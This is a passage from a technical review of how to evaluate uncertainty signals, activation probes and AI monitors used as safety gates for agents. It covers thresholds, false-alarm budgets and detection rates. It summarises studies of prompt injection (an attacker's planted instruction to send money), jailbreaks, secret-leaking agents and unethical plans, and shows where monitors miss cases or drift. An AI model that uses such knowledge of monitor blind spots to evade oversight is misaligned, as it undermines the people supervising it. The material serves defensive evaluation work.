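At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the three signals are almost equally good, but at 1%, one catches half of the bad cases and another does no better than chance. When the bad cases' scores are widely spread, many are far above the score of any harmless case. When the scores are bunched together, they are all only a little above the average harmless score, so the highest-scoring harmless cases outrank nearly all of the bad ones.

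Real scores may not be normally distributed. Stated confidences, for instance, tend to cluster at a few round numbers, so there may be no threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. But Li and colleagues do report precision and the share of failures caught at two thresholds, averaged over the 15 combinations. Together with their average failure rate of 62%, these figures imply the rough false-alarm rates in the last column.

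| Point in the run | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| End | 80 | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| End | 90 | 76% | 88% | 17% |

The end-of-run figures are close to those from the normal model with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.88. Extending that curve to a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a detection rate of about 25%. This is a guess based on two averaged points, but it is probably better than a guess based on the AUROC alone.

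If only 0.2% of cases were bad, as in the example of 10,000 actions, the 95% precision would fall to about 2%.

Stated confidence was also far too high. Halfway through the runs, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and subtracting 30 points from every score would leave the ranking unchanged. An operator who sets the threshold at a confidence of 80, expecting an 80% chance of success, would be badly misled.

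### How researchers grade these signals

The survey by Liang and colleagues lists the kinds of measure researchers used to evaluate each uncertainty method. Its table includes 41 methods that use a model's hidden states. Researchers evaluated 33 of them with ranking measures, such as AUROC, and 24 of those 33 with ranking measures alone. Most of the 41 methods were developed for single answers, not for agents. The survey's categories are too broad to show whether any of the evaluations also reported the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

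Oh and colleagues used AUROC and two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, to test signals on simulated customer-service tasks. The AUROCs ran from 0.468 to 0.685, so several signals were close to chance. The rank correlations may look like independent evidence, but when the outcome is simply success or failure and no scores are tied, Spearman's correlation is just a rescaled AUROC:

$$\rho = \sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}\;(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1),$$

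where $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail. Kendall's is the same with a 2 in place of the 3. Rank correlation therefore reveals nothing more about low false-alarm rates than AUROC does, and it also varies with the failure rate. On telephone-support tasks, negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.645 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.624 for GPT-4.1, but the Spearman correlations were 0.093 and 0.214. The order reversed because Kimi-K2.5 failed only 3.5% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 failed 48%.

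Rejection curves come closer to describing a gate. The evaluator discards outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. Liu and colleagues report the prediction rejection ratio, which summarises this curve in one number. A signal that discards outputs in random order scores about 0, and one that discards all the errors first scores 1. When four agents based on Qwen3-8B answered medical questions in sequence, passing uncertainty from one agent to the next raised the ratio for stated confidence from 0.217 to 0.482 and the AUROC from 0.600 to 0.791. But the ratio, like AUROC, averages over a whole curve, so it does not show how many errors the signal would catch if the operator could discard only one output in a hundred.

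A few agent studies fix the false-alarm rate. *Telling FIBS*, for instance, reports the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, though its probes test for falsehood rather than uncertainty.

Sometimes there are too few errors for any measure to be reliable. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, compared five signals on the same 60 answers to arithmetic problems, only 4 of which were wrong. Average token log-probability had the highest AUROC, 0.821, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.475 to 1. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.750, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.

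All three extra samples supported the original answer on 58 of the 60 problems, including all 56 correct answers and two of the four wrong ones. The other two wrong answers therefore rank as more uncertain than every correct answer and earn a full point per pair, while the two that tie with the correct answers earn half a point. This gives the AUROC of (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.750. The signal also caught two of the four errors with no false alarms, which sounds much better than an AUROC of 0.750, but with only four errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

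Sethi also points out that the number of errors limits what a trial of a gate can show. If a gate can only replace wrong answers with right ones, it can improve at most 4 of these 60 outcomes. The usual test for paired results needs six changes in the same direction to reach significance, so even a perfect gate would not have produced a significant result. Counting the outcomes a gate could improve is also worthwhile before testing an uncertainty signal on an agent that rarely does harm.

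Another of Sethi's experiments shows that an uncertainty signal with a very high AUROC may not improve outcomes. A small model attempted 30 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The signal was the model's agreement with itself across reworded prompts, and it ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.990. But when the agent tried another action in response to low agreement, it succeeded on the same 11 tasks as before and made more than four times as many model calls. The problem is less serious for a gate that blocks an action or asks a person, since stopping a harmful action is useful even if the agent has no better one to propose.

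### Judging actions by their predicted consequences

Some monitors are built to predict what an agent's actions will lead to, which is closer to a safety gate's purpose than predicting wrong answers. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from a plan's early steps that it will end in something unethical. In one example, an agent running university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts the weights of a scoring scheme and discusses how applicants fit with staff. Each step looks legitimate, but the agent is preparing to pre-select candidates with ties to particular staff members. The benchmark has 1,000 short plans written by a language model, half of them ethical, and the monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

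The main measure is F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}.$$

With equal numbers of ethical and unethical plans, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in every subject area, higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613. A monitor can therefore score well on F1 and still be useless for gating actions.

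*PreAct-Bench* gives no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but it reports miss rates and the precision each monitor would have if 8% of plans were unethical. These two figures are enough to estimate each monitor's false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | F1 | Detection rate | Precision at 8% | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 86% | 0.349 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 69% | 1.000 | 0% |
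| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 73% | 0.892 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 68% | 0.445 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 56% | 0.828 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 | 48% | 0.878 | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 38% | 0.896 | 0.4% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1, but a gate with a false-alarm budget of 1% could not use it at this operating point. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-30B stay within that budget and catch around 70% of unethical plans. But the benchmark has about 500 ethical plans, so false-alarm rates below 1% are based on a handful of false alarms.

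The table also complicates one of the benchmark's main findings, that letting a model reason before it answers makes it a worse monitor. This holds for Qwen3-30B, which loses a third of its detections with almost no reduction in false alarms. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's detection rate falls from 68% to 56%, but its false-alarm rate falls from 7.4% to about 1%, so an operator with a tight false-alarm budget would prefer that version.

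*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the monitors in the table qualifies. With 8% prevalence and a detection rate of 75%, that standard allows a false-alarm rate of at most 2.8%. But the 8% figure is based on how often users make malicious requests, and harmful actions by agents may be much rarer. If 0.2% of plans were unethical, the limit would be 0.06%.

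MLE-World predicts the output of programs that train machine-learning models. These programs can run for hours, so an agent can save time by relying on the predicted output when the world model's confidence is high and running the program only when it is low. An alarm therefore triggers the action instead of stopping it. A false alarm is an unnecessary program run, and a miss is a wrong prediction that the agent relies on.

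The world model's predicted output matched the real one for 77.9% of the 1,700 programs that Ko and colleagues had kept out of training, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried. Matches were more common when the world model was more confident. The gate saved 30% to 40% of the time spent running programs, while the agent's average ranking in machine-learning competitions changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, depending on how it searched for solutions. In a separate test, a gate that skipped runs at random needed more running time to reach a similar ranking, so the confidence score did help the gate choose which runs to skip.

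Ko and colleagues set different thresholds depending on how much harm a false alarm would do. A program that is going to crash usually does so within seconds, so the gate has a higher confidence threshold for predicted crashes than for predicted successes. To evaluate the signal, they sort the programs by confidence and measure how often predictions match the actual results in each fifth. They evaluate the gate by time saved. Neither measure gives the share of wrong predictions caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

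Zhao and colleagues' study of predictive guardrails is the most direct test of world models as safety gates. Its world models predict whether an action, or one several steps later, will break a safety rule. The researchers score these predictions on accuracy, precision, recall and whether the model identifies the right rule, but they report no result at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also run agents with and without the guardrail and compare how well the agents follow the rules and how much of the work they complete, each scored from 0 to 100.

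On office tasks with restricted tools and data, a guardrail that blocked risky actions raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score from 64.4 to 74.5 but lowered its completion score from 85.7 to 77.3. Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score rose by 2.7 points, and its completion score did not fall. Without false-alarm rates, it is hard to tell whether the guardrail predicted harm better for GLM-5.3-Flash or just blocked more. Lost work is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because an agent can often finish another way after a needless block.

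In one of the study's experiments, the researchers reversed the world model's predictions, so that the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The reversed gate probably looked safer because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule.

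## Activation probes: high AUROC and few detections

An activation probe scores a language model's internal state rather than its output. Probes often reach AUROCs above 0.9, but Gao found that such a probe can detect few or no bad cases at a threshold set for a tight false-alarm budget. A probe's score estimates how likely something bad is, not how far to trust a prediction, so it is not strictly an uncertainty signal. But a gate uses both kinds of score the same way, and both have the same problems with thresholds and repeated alarms.

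### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model's activations are a long list of numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, the probe's output is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The language model itself does not change. Some probes read only the last token of a prompt, while others average over all the tokens. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes were also linear, but needed no labelled dataset.

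Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise prompts where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with about a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

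McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the probes could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could serve as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

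A somewhat higher AUROC can greatly increase the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests had a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models and detected 80% of these requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores of harmless and bad cases followed normal distributions with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.982 would give detection rates of 33% and 74% at the same false-alarm rate.

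### Three tests with locked thresholds

Gao tested probes in four settings, but one, with web agents, had too few harmless cases to set a usable threshold. The first of the other three uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes prompts. In the second, before Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, starts its answer, probes predict whether it will refuse the request. In the third, probes predict whether a tool-using agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted. Of the three, only this one is about harmful actions.

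In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text, a probe, and a combination of the two. For high-stakes prompts, the text monitor is a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt. In the other two settings, it also uses a 14-billion-parameter language model's forecasts of what will happen, based on the same text.

The model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information that the text lacks, and an ideal text monitor could do at least as well as any probe. When a probe beats a text monitor, it may be because the activations put the relevant information in a form that a simple classifier can learn from fewer examples.

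Gao set each threshold before testing, using separate calibration data and a rule designed to keep the false-alarm rate within the budget with 95% confidence. The rule is cautious, so the actual false-alarm rate should usually be well below the budget.

### High-stakes prompts and refusals

The table shows results for the first two settings. The false-alarm rates are those actually observed, and "detected" is the share of high-stakes prompts or refusals that raised an alarm.

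| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.7% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes prompts, probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes prompts, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
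| Refusals, probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |

The combined monitors detected 64% of high-stakes prompts and 72% of refusals at the 5% false-alarm budget. Both monitors fell short of Gao's preset 80% minimum at both budgets.

The 64% figure understates how well the monitor can detect high-stakes prompts, and much of the apparent weakness comes from a cautious threshold. The threshold set for a 5% budget produced false alarms on only 0.7% of ordinary prompts. At the threshold set for a 10% budget, the monitor detected 74% of high-stakes prompts, with false alarms on 2.3% of ordinary ones. Because an ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, the monitor must detect at least 74% on the same test data at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%.

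Setting the threshold cautiously matters less for refusals. At a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined monitor's detection rate must lie between 72% and 78%, the detection rates at its two thresholds. When Gao tried a less cautious threshold for the probe alone at the 5% budget, detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Detection is limited mainly because many refusals score in the same range as the highest-scoring requests that the model answers.

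Adding the probe helped in both settings. For high-stakes prompts, it raised AUROC by only 0.017 but raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 43. However, the two monitors did not have exactly the same false-alarm rate, and the gain at the 10% budget was 8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The comparison is cleaner for refusals because the combined monitor detected more than the text monitor, with fewer false alarms, at both budgets.

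Gao reports that 207 of the refusal test's 969 distinct requests also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor still detected 71% at the 5% false-alarm budget, 8 points more than the text monitor.

### Planted instructions in AgentDojo

The third setting uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, with simulated environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while planted text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent achieved that goal.

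Gao's agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The monitors score the agent just after it receives the planted text and before its next action. The agent attempted each case ten times with different random seeds. A case counts as positive if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in at least one scored attempt, and as negative if at least one scored attempt was safe, so a case can be both. Of the 82 usable test cases, 38 were positive and 75 were negative, with 31 counted as both.

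| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget (of 75) | Detected (of 38) | False alarms, 10% budget (of 75) | Detected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.786 per case | 2 | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| Probe, last token | 0.803 per case | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Combined | 0.799 per case | 0 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.922 per run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The probe that averages over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. The AUROC compares single runs, while the detection count compares each case's highest score from up to ten attempts. The other three monitors have per-case AUROCs of about 0.8, but Gao doesn't give a per-case AUROC for this probe.

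The probe's zero detections depend partly on the threshold. At the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm budget, the same probe caught 4 of the 38 cases, still with no false alarms. It could therefore have caught at least 4 within a true 5% false-alarm rate, though that is only 11%. Even at the locked threshold, catching 0 of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases but had only 38, and so formally labels the test as having insufficient support, although two more cases would hardly have changed the result. Gao did not add cases after seeing the results because that would have undermined the locked design.

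Adding the probe to the text monitor did not help here, though it did in the other settings. Gao had seen signs of this in the training data, where the text monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than the combined monitor, but ran the planned test anyway.

At the 5% budget, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the Slack environment. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack. A gate that meets its budget on average can still raise too many false alarms for people who use it for one kind of task.

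### What counts as one false alarm

A false-alarm rate is meaningful only if the evaluator specifies the alarm unit, meaning what counts as one case. This might be a single action, a whole run, or a task with all its retries. If a gate checks every action and halts the run at any alarm, it has 20 chances to needlessly stop a run of 20 harmless actions.

Suppose that each chance has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ chances is

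$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This is the same formula that gives a random detector's chance of catching a long event, here applied to false alarms. Without independence, the rate depends on how the alarms overlap, but it always satisfies

$$p \le R \le \min(1,\, np).$$

The lower bound applies when each unit has either no alarms or one at every chance, and the upper bound applies when no unit has more than one. The table gives the results for a 5% rate per chance. Its last row gives the rate per chance that would produce a 5% rate per unit, assuming independence.

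| Number of chances | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm, if independent | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| Highest possible rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Rate per chance needed for 5% per unit | 5% | 1.02% | 0.51% | 0.26% |

Breast-cancer screening comes close to the independent case. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied nearly 3 million examinations. With annual screening, 8.2% of digital mammograms led to a false recall. They estimated that 56.3% of women would have at least one false recall over ten years, compared with the 57.5% given by the formula.

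An agent's false alarms may cluster within episodes. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on an agent that holds a secret, such as an access token, while another agent presses it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. The probe scores every call to the model before the model writes its reply. At a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. The episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one and been halted, but only 59% had one.

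Raghav then chose a stricter threshold, at which only about one in twenty of these harmless episodes had an alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%), even though its AUROC for detecting leaking calls was 0.98. Raghav chose the threshold on the test data to illustrate the trade-off, so even the 26% may be optimistic. If an alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the false-alarm rate per call determines the workload, but if it stops the agent, the rate per episode matters more.

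Some monitors set the threshold for a whole output or run instead of a single step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) flags an output if any step crosses the threshold, and calibrates the threshold for that rule. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agent runs, setting the threshold on successful runs so that about 10% of them would raise an alarm at some point. Its monitor, which reads the text of a run, caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

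Gao's unit of ten attempts represents a system that may retry a task, where a false alarm on any safe attempt takes a reviewer's time. It does not represent an agent that tries each task once, or a gate that stops at the first alarm and so prevents the later attempts that Gao's method still counts.

The results depended strongly on the unit of analysis. Using only the first attempt at each case and a newly calibrated threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 using all ten attempts. When Gao repeated the analysis on each of the ten attempts separately, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, so a single attempt per case did not give a stable estimate.

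### Thresholds that do not carry over

At the 10% budget on AgentDojo, the last-token probe detected 20 of the 38 positive cases, far more than the 2 reported above, but its realised false-alarm rate was 18.7%, almost twice the budget. The text and combined monitors both reached 20.0%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the probe's 14 false alarms among the 75 negative cases. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless calibration scores, so new cases of the same kind should exceed it about 5% of the time, which would mean about 4 false alarms. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more is 0.17%, even allowing for random variation in the calibration data. The test cases must have differed from the calibration cases in some way that raised their scores. The two sets used different user tasks, but Gao did not identify the exact cause. The text monitor also raised too many false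 alarms, so the cause was not specific to activations.

A misplaced threshold is a different problem from poor separation, where too many harmless cases score as high as the bad ones. Recalibrating on new data that resemble the deployment can fix the threshold but not the overlap in scores. To find out which problem a gate has, an evaluator can choose a threshold on the test data that uses exactly the whole false-alarm budget. If detection is good at that threshold, the locked threshold was the problem, and if it is still poor, the gate needs a better score.

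In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found both problems in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from a curated dataset, but a linear probe's false-alarm rate on prompts from real users was between 12% and 20%, depending on the language model.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% or below, but it also lowered detection. The Llama-2 probe's average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71%, and the rate for another model, Vicuna, fell from 77% to 40%. Much of the original detection had depended on a false-alarm rate above the budget. At a 1% budget, the Llama-2 probe detected only 36% of jailbreaks, although its mean AUROC was 0.95.

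A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate when the bad cases have similar scores. Another detector in the study had an AUROC of 0.942 on jailbreaks that add a suffix to the harmful request. It caught 11% of them at a realised false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, because the ranking is good but the attacks score just below the threshold. They contrast it with a ranking failure, such as the Llama-3 probe's AUROC of 0.586 on the same kind of attack, which changing the threshold can't fix.

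Calibration can also fail if it uses the probe's training data. Raghav set the threshold for whole episodes on the probe's training episodes, and the probe then flagged 29% of harmless test episodes instead of about 5%, probably because a probe separates its training examples better than new ones.

Monitors that compare texts can fail in the same way. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that, at its calibrated threshold, raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new kinds of requests and source material, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

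Changes to the monitored model can make the scores themselves less informative. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models and kept the probes fixed while updating the models. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely did little harm. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

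Detection at low false-alarm rates fell much further than AUROC. Across all the updates, the median loss for probes of high-stakes prompts was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate allows only one or two false alarms in a test set of this size, so the exact loss is uncertain. Most of the information was still in the activations, but in a different form from the one the probe had learned. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels.

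New kinds of input can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and designed new types of probe to handle long prompts. An agent's history grows with every action, so a gate that works early in a run may also need testing on much longer histories.

### Lower AUROC, more detections

Fixing poor separation requires better scores, and one way to get them is to train directly for low false-alarm rates. Gao retrained the refusal probe to maximise partial AUC over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

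| Training of the refusal probe | AUROC | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Partial AUC up to 10% | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

The new probe had a lower AUROC but worked better for a gate, with more detections and fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the wrong probe for a 10% false-alarm budget. Training for partial AUC can improve separation among the highest-scoring cases by giving up accuracy among the lower-scoring harmless ones.

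In a version trained for the 5% false-alarm budget, detection at that budget fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. The version may have overfit to the few harmless cases within the budget, as Ueda and Fujino suggested for their telescope images.

The improvement at 10% is modest: about 16 more refusals detected out of roughly 490. Gao had already looked at the test results before trying the new training method, and treats the experiment as exploratory. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection within the budget can move in opposite directions, but not that training for partial AUC is a reliable improvement.

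### How far the results generalise

Probes beat the text monitors at low false-alarm rates in two of Gao's three settings, and Gao does not argue that probes fail in general. The settings were not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate how often probes fail. Both successes came from benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had seen. The AgentDojo test was planned in advance, but it covers one small agent, one layer of its activations and one type of attack.

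A probe also appears more useful when it is compared with a weaker text monitor. Gao did not give the probes and text monitors equal computation, so the comparisons do not show which performs better for the same amount. In Raghav's study, a probe caught 82% of leaking calls, while a language model with no training on the task caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. But a simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the same labelled calls as the probe, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with the probe's 0.98. Most of the probe's advantage over the language model therefore came from training on labelled examples, not from access to activations.

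Gao did not measure the consequences of false alarms or how much harm correct alarms prevent. A probe that detects 64% of bad cases might be worth using as a first check that takes little compute, even though it falls below the 80% minimum Gao chose for these tests. Gao also did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to keep their scores below its threshold.

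## When no threshold fits the budget: too few harmless cases and tied scores

In the fourth setting of Gao's study, a probe for web agents had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were too few harmless cases to set a threshold for a false-alarm budget of 5% or even 10%. The gate therefore stayed off and raised no alarms. Even with plenty of harmless cases, there may be no usable threshold for a tight budget if many of those cases share the highest score. AUROC doesn't show either problem because it is calculated without choosing a threshold.

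### Why the web-agent gate stayed off

The agent works in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, on tasks from the benchmark ST-WebAgentBench. The bad event is a failed task, and the probe reads a language model's activations before each browser action. Gao counts all runs of one task template as a single case, since they are variations on the same request and their scores are not independent. The test set therefore has only 28 independent harmless cases, despite its 2,237 scored actions, and the calibration data had 23.

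Gao accepts a threshold only with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is within the budget. Suppose that the evaluator puts the threshold at the highest of $m$ harmless calibration scores. Let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above $\alpha$ only if the threshold lies below $t_\alpha$, which means that all $m$ calibration scores lie below it. Each one does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for independent cases the chance of this is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping it to 5% or less requires

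$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The minimum number of harmless cases is roughly 3 divided by the budget. With fewer, no threshold below the highest calibration score helps, because lower thresholds give more false alarms.

With 23 cases, the lowest budget that Gao could have certified was 12.2%. The 10% budget was just out of reach, since a threshold at the highest of the 23 scores stays within it with 91% confidence. The confidence would have been only 69% for a 5% budget and 21% for a 1% budget.

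These minimums apply only to harmless cases that were not used to train the score. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data. A score trained on very little data will probably detect less, but the guarantee on its false-alarm rate still holds.

### How more harmless cases buy detections

The rule comes from Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They wanted to limit one kind of error with high confidence, for any classifier and any score distribution.

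To test what happens without such a rule, they simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless and 500 bad cases. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the false-alarm rate in the data at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

With more than the minimum number of cases, the evaluator can use a lower threshold. If it is the $r$-th highest of $m$ harmless scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only when fewer than $r$ of those scores lie above $t_\alpha$. The probability of that is

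$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{i}\, \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{m-i}.$$

The evaluator takes the largest $r$ for which this sum is at most 5%. With $r = 1$, it reduces to $(1-\alpha)^m$. (The discussion in Tong and colleagues' paper swaps two of the minimums: 29 cases are enough for a 10% budget at 95% confidence, and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.)

The table shows how much additional harmless cases help at a budget of 1%. A threshold set at the $r$-th highest harmless score has, on average, a true false-alarm rate of $r/(m+1)$. The last column applies these thresholds to the invented signal A, which catches 60% of harmful mispredictions at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

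| Harmless cases | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Caught by signal A, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 19% |
| 473 | 2nd highest | 0.42% | 25% |
| 913 | 5th highest | 0.55% | 32% |
| 1,568 | 10th highest | 0.64% | 38% |

An operator with only 299 harmless cases gives up about two thirds of signal A's detections to be certain of staying within the budget. Gao's threshold for high-stakes prompts was so strict for the same reason. With 69 calibration cases, a 5% budget allowed only the highest score as the threshold.

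The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are independent and that later harmless cases come from the same source. The second assumption evidently failed on AgentDojo. More calibration cases make the threshold more precise but can't correct for a change in the kind of task.

### Zero false alarms

If no threshold qualifies, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity. The gate then has a false-alarm rate of 0%, which could be mistaken for a good result, but it also detects nothing. Gao calls these zeros "mechanical" and reports that the gate abstained.

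A gate that works can also raise no false alarms because the test was small. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 28 harmless cases. Gao had required 29 harmless test cases, so the web-agent setting was one short in testing and six short in calibration for the 10% budget. The minimums in the first table also apply to test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a gate's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 independent harmless test cases with no alarms.

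### How far to trust a detection rate

Too few bad cases cause a similar problem for the detection rate. The true detection rate of Gao's probe that caught 0 of 38 positive cases on AgentDojo could still be about 9%, which is the upper end of an exact 95% interval. A probe with a detection rate of $p$ misses all 38 cases with probability $(1-p)^{38}$. The upper end is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 2.5%, with the other 2.5% reserved for errors in the opposite direction:

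$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/38} = 0.0925.$$

The interval therefore runs from 0 to 9.3%.

When the count is not zero, both ends of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval must be calculated. The upper end is the detection rate at which a count at or below the observed one has a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which a count at or above it has that probability. For the text monitor, which caught 2 of 38, the interval is 0.6% to 17.8%. This overlaps so much with the probe's interval that the two extra detections provide little evidence about which monitor is better.

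The usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is zero for 0 of 38, which wrongly implies that the detection rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated evaluations to test intervals based on this standard error. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. For 0 of 38, the choice among these three hardly matters, since the Wilson interval ends at 9.2% and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior at 9.0%.

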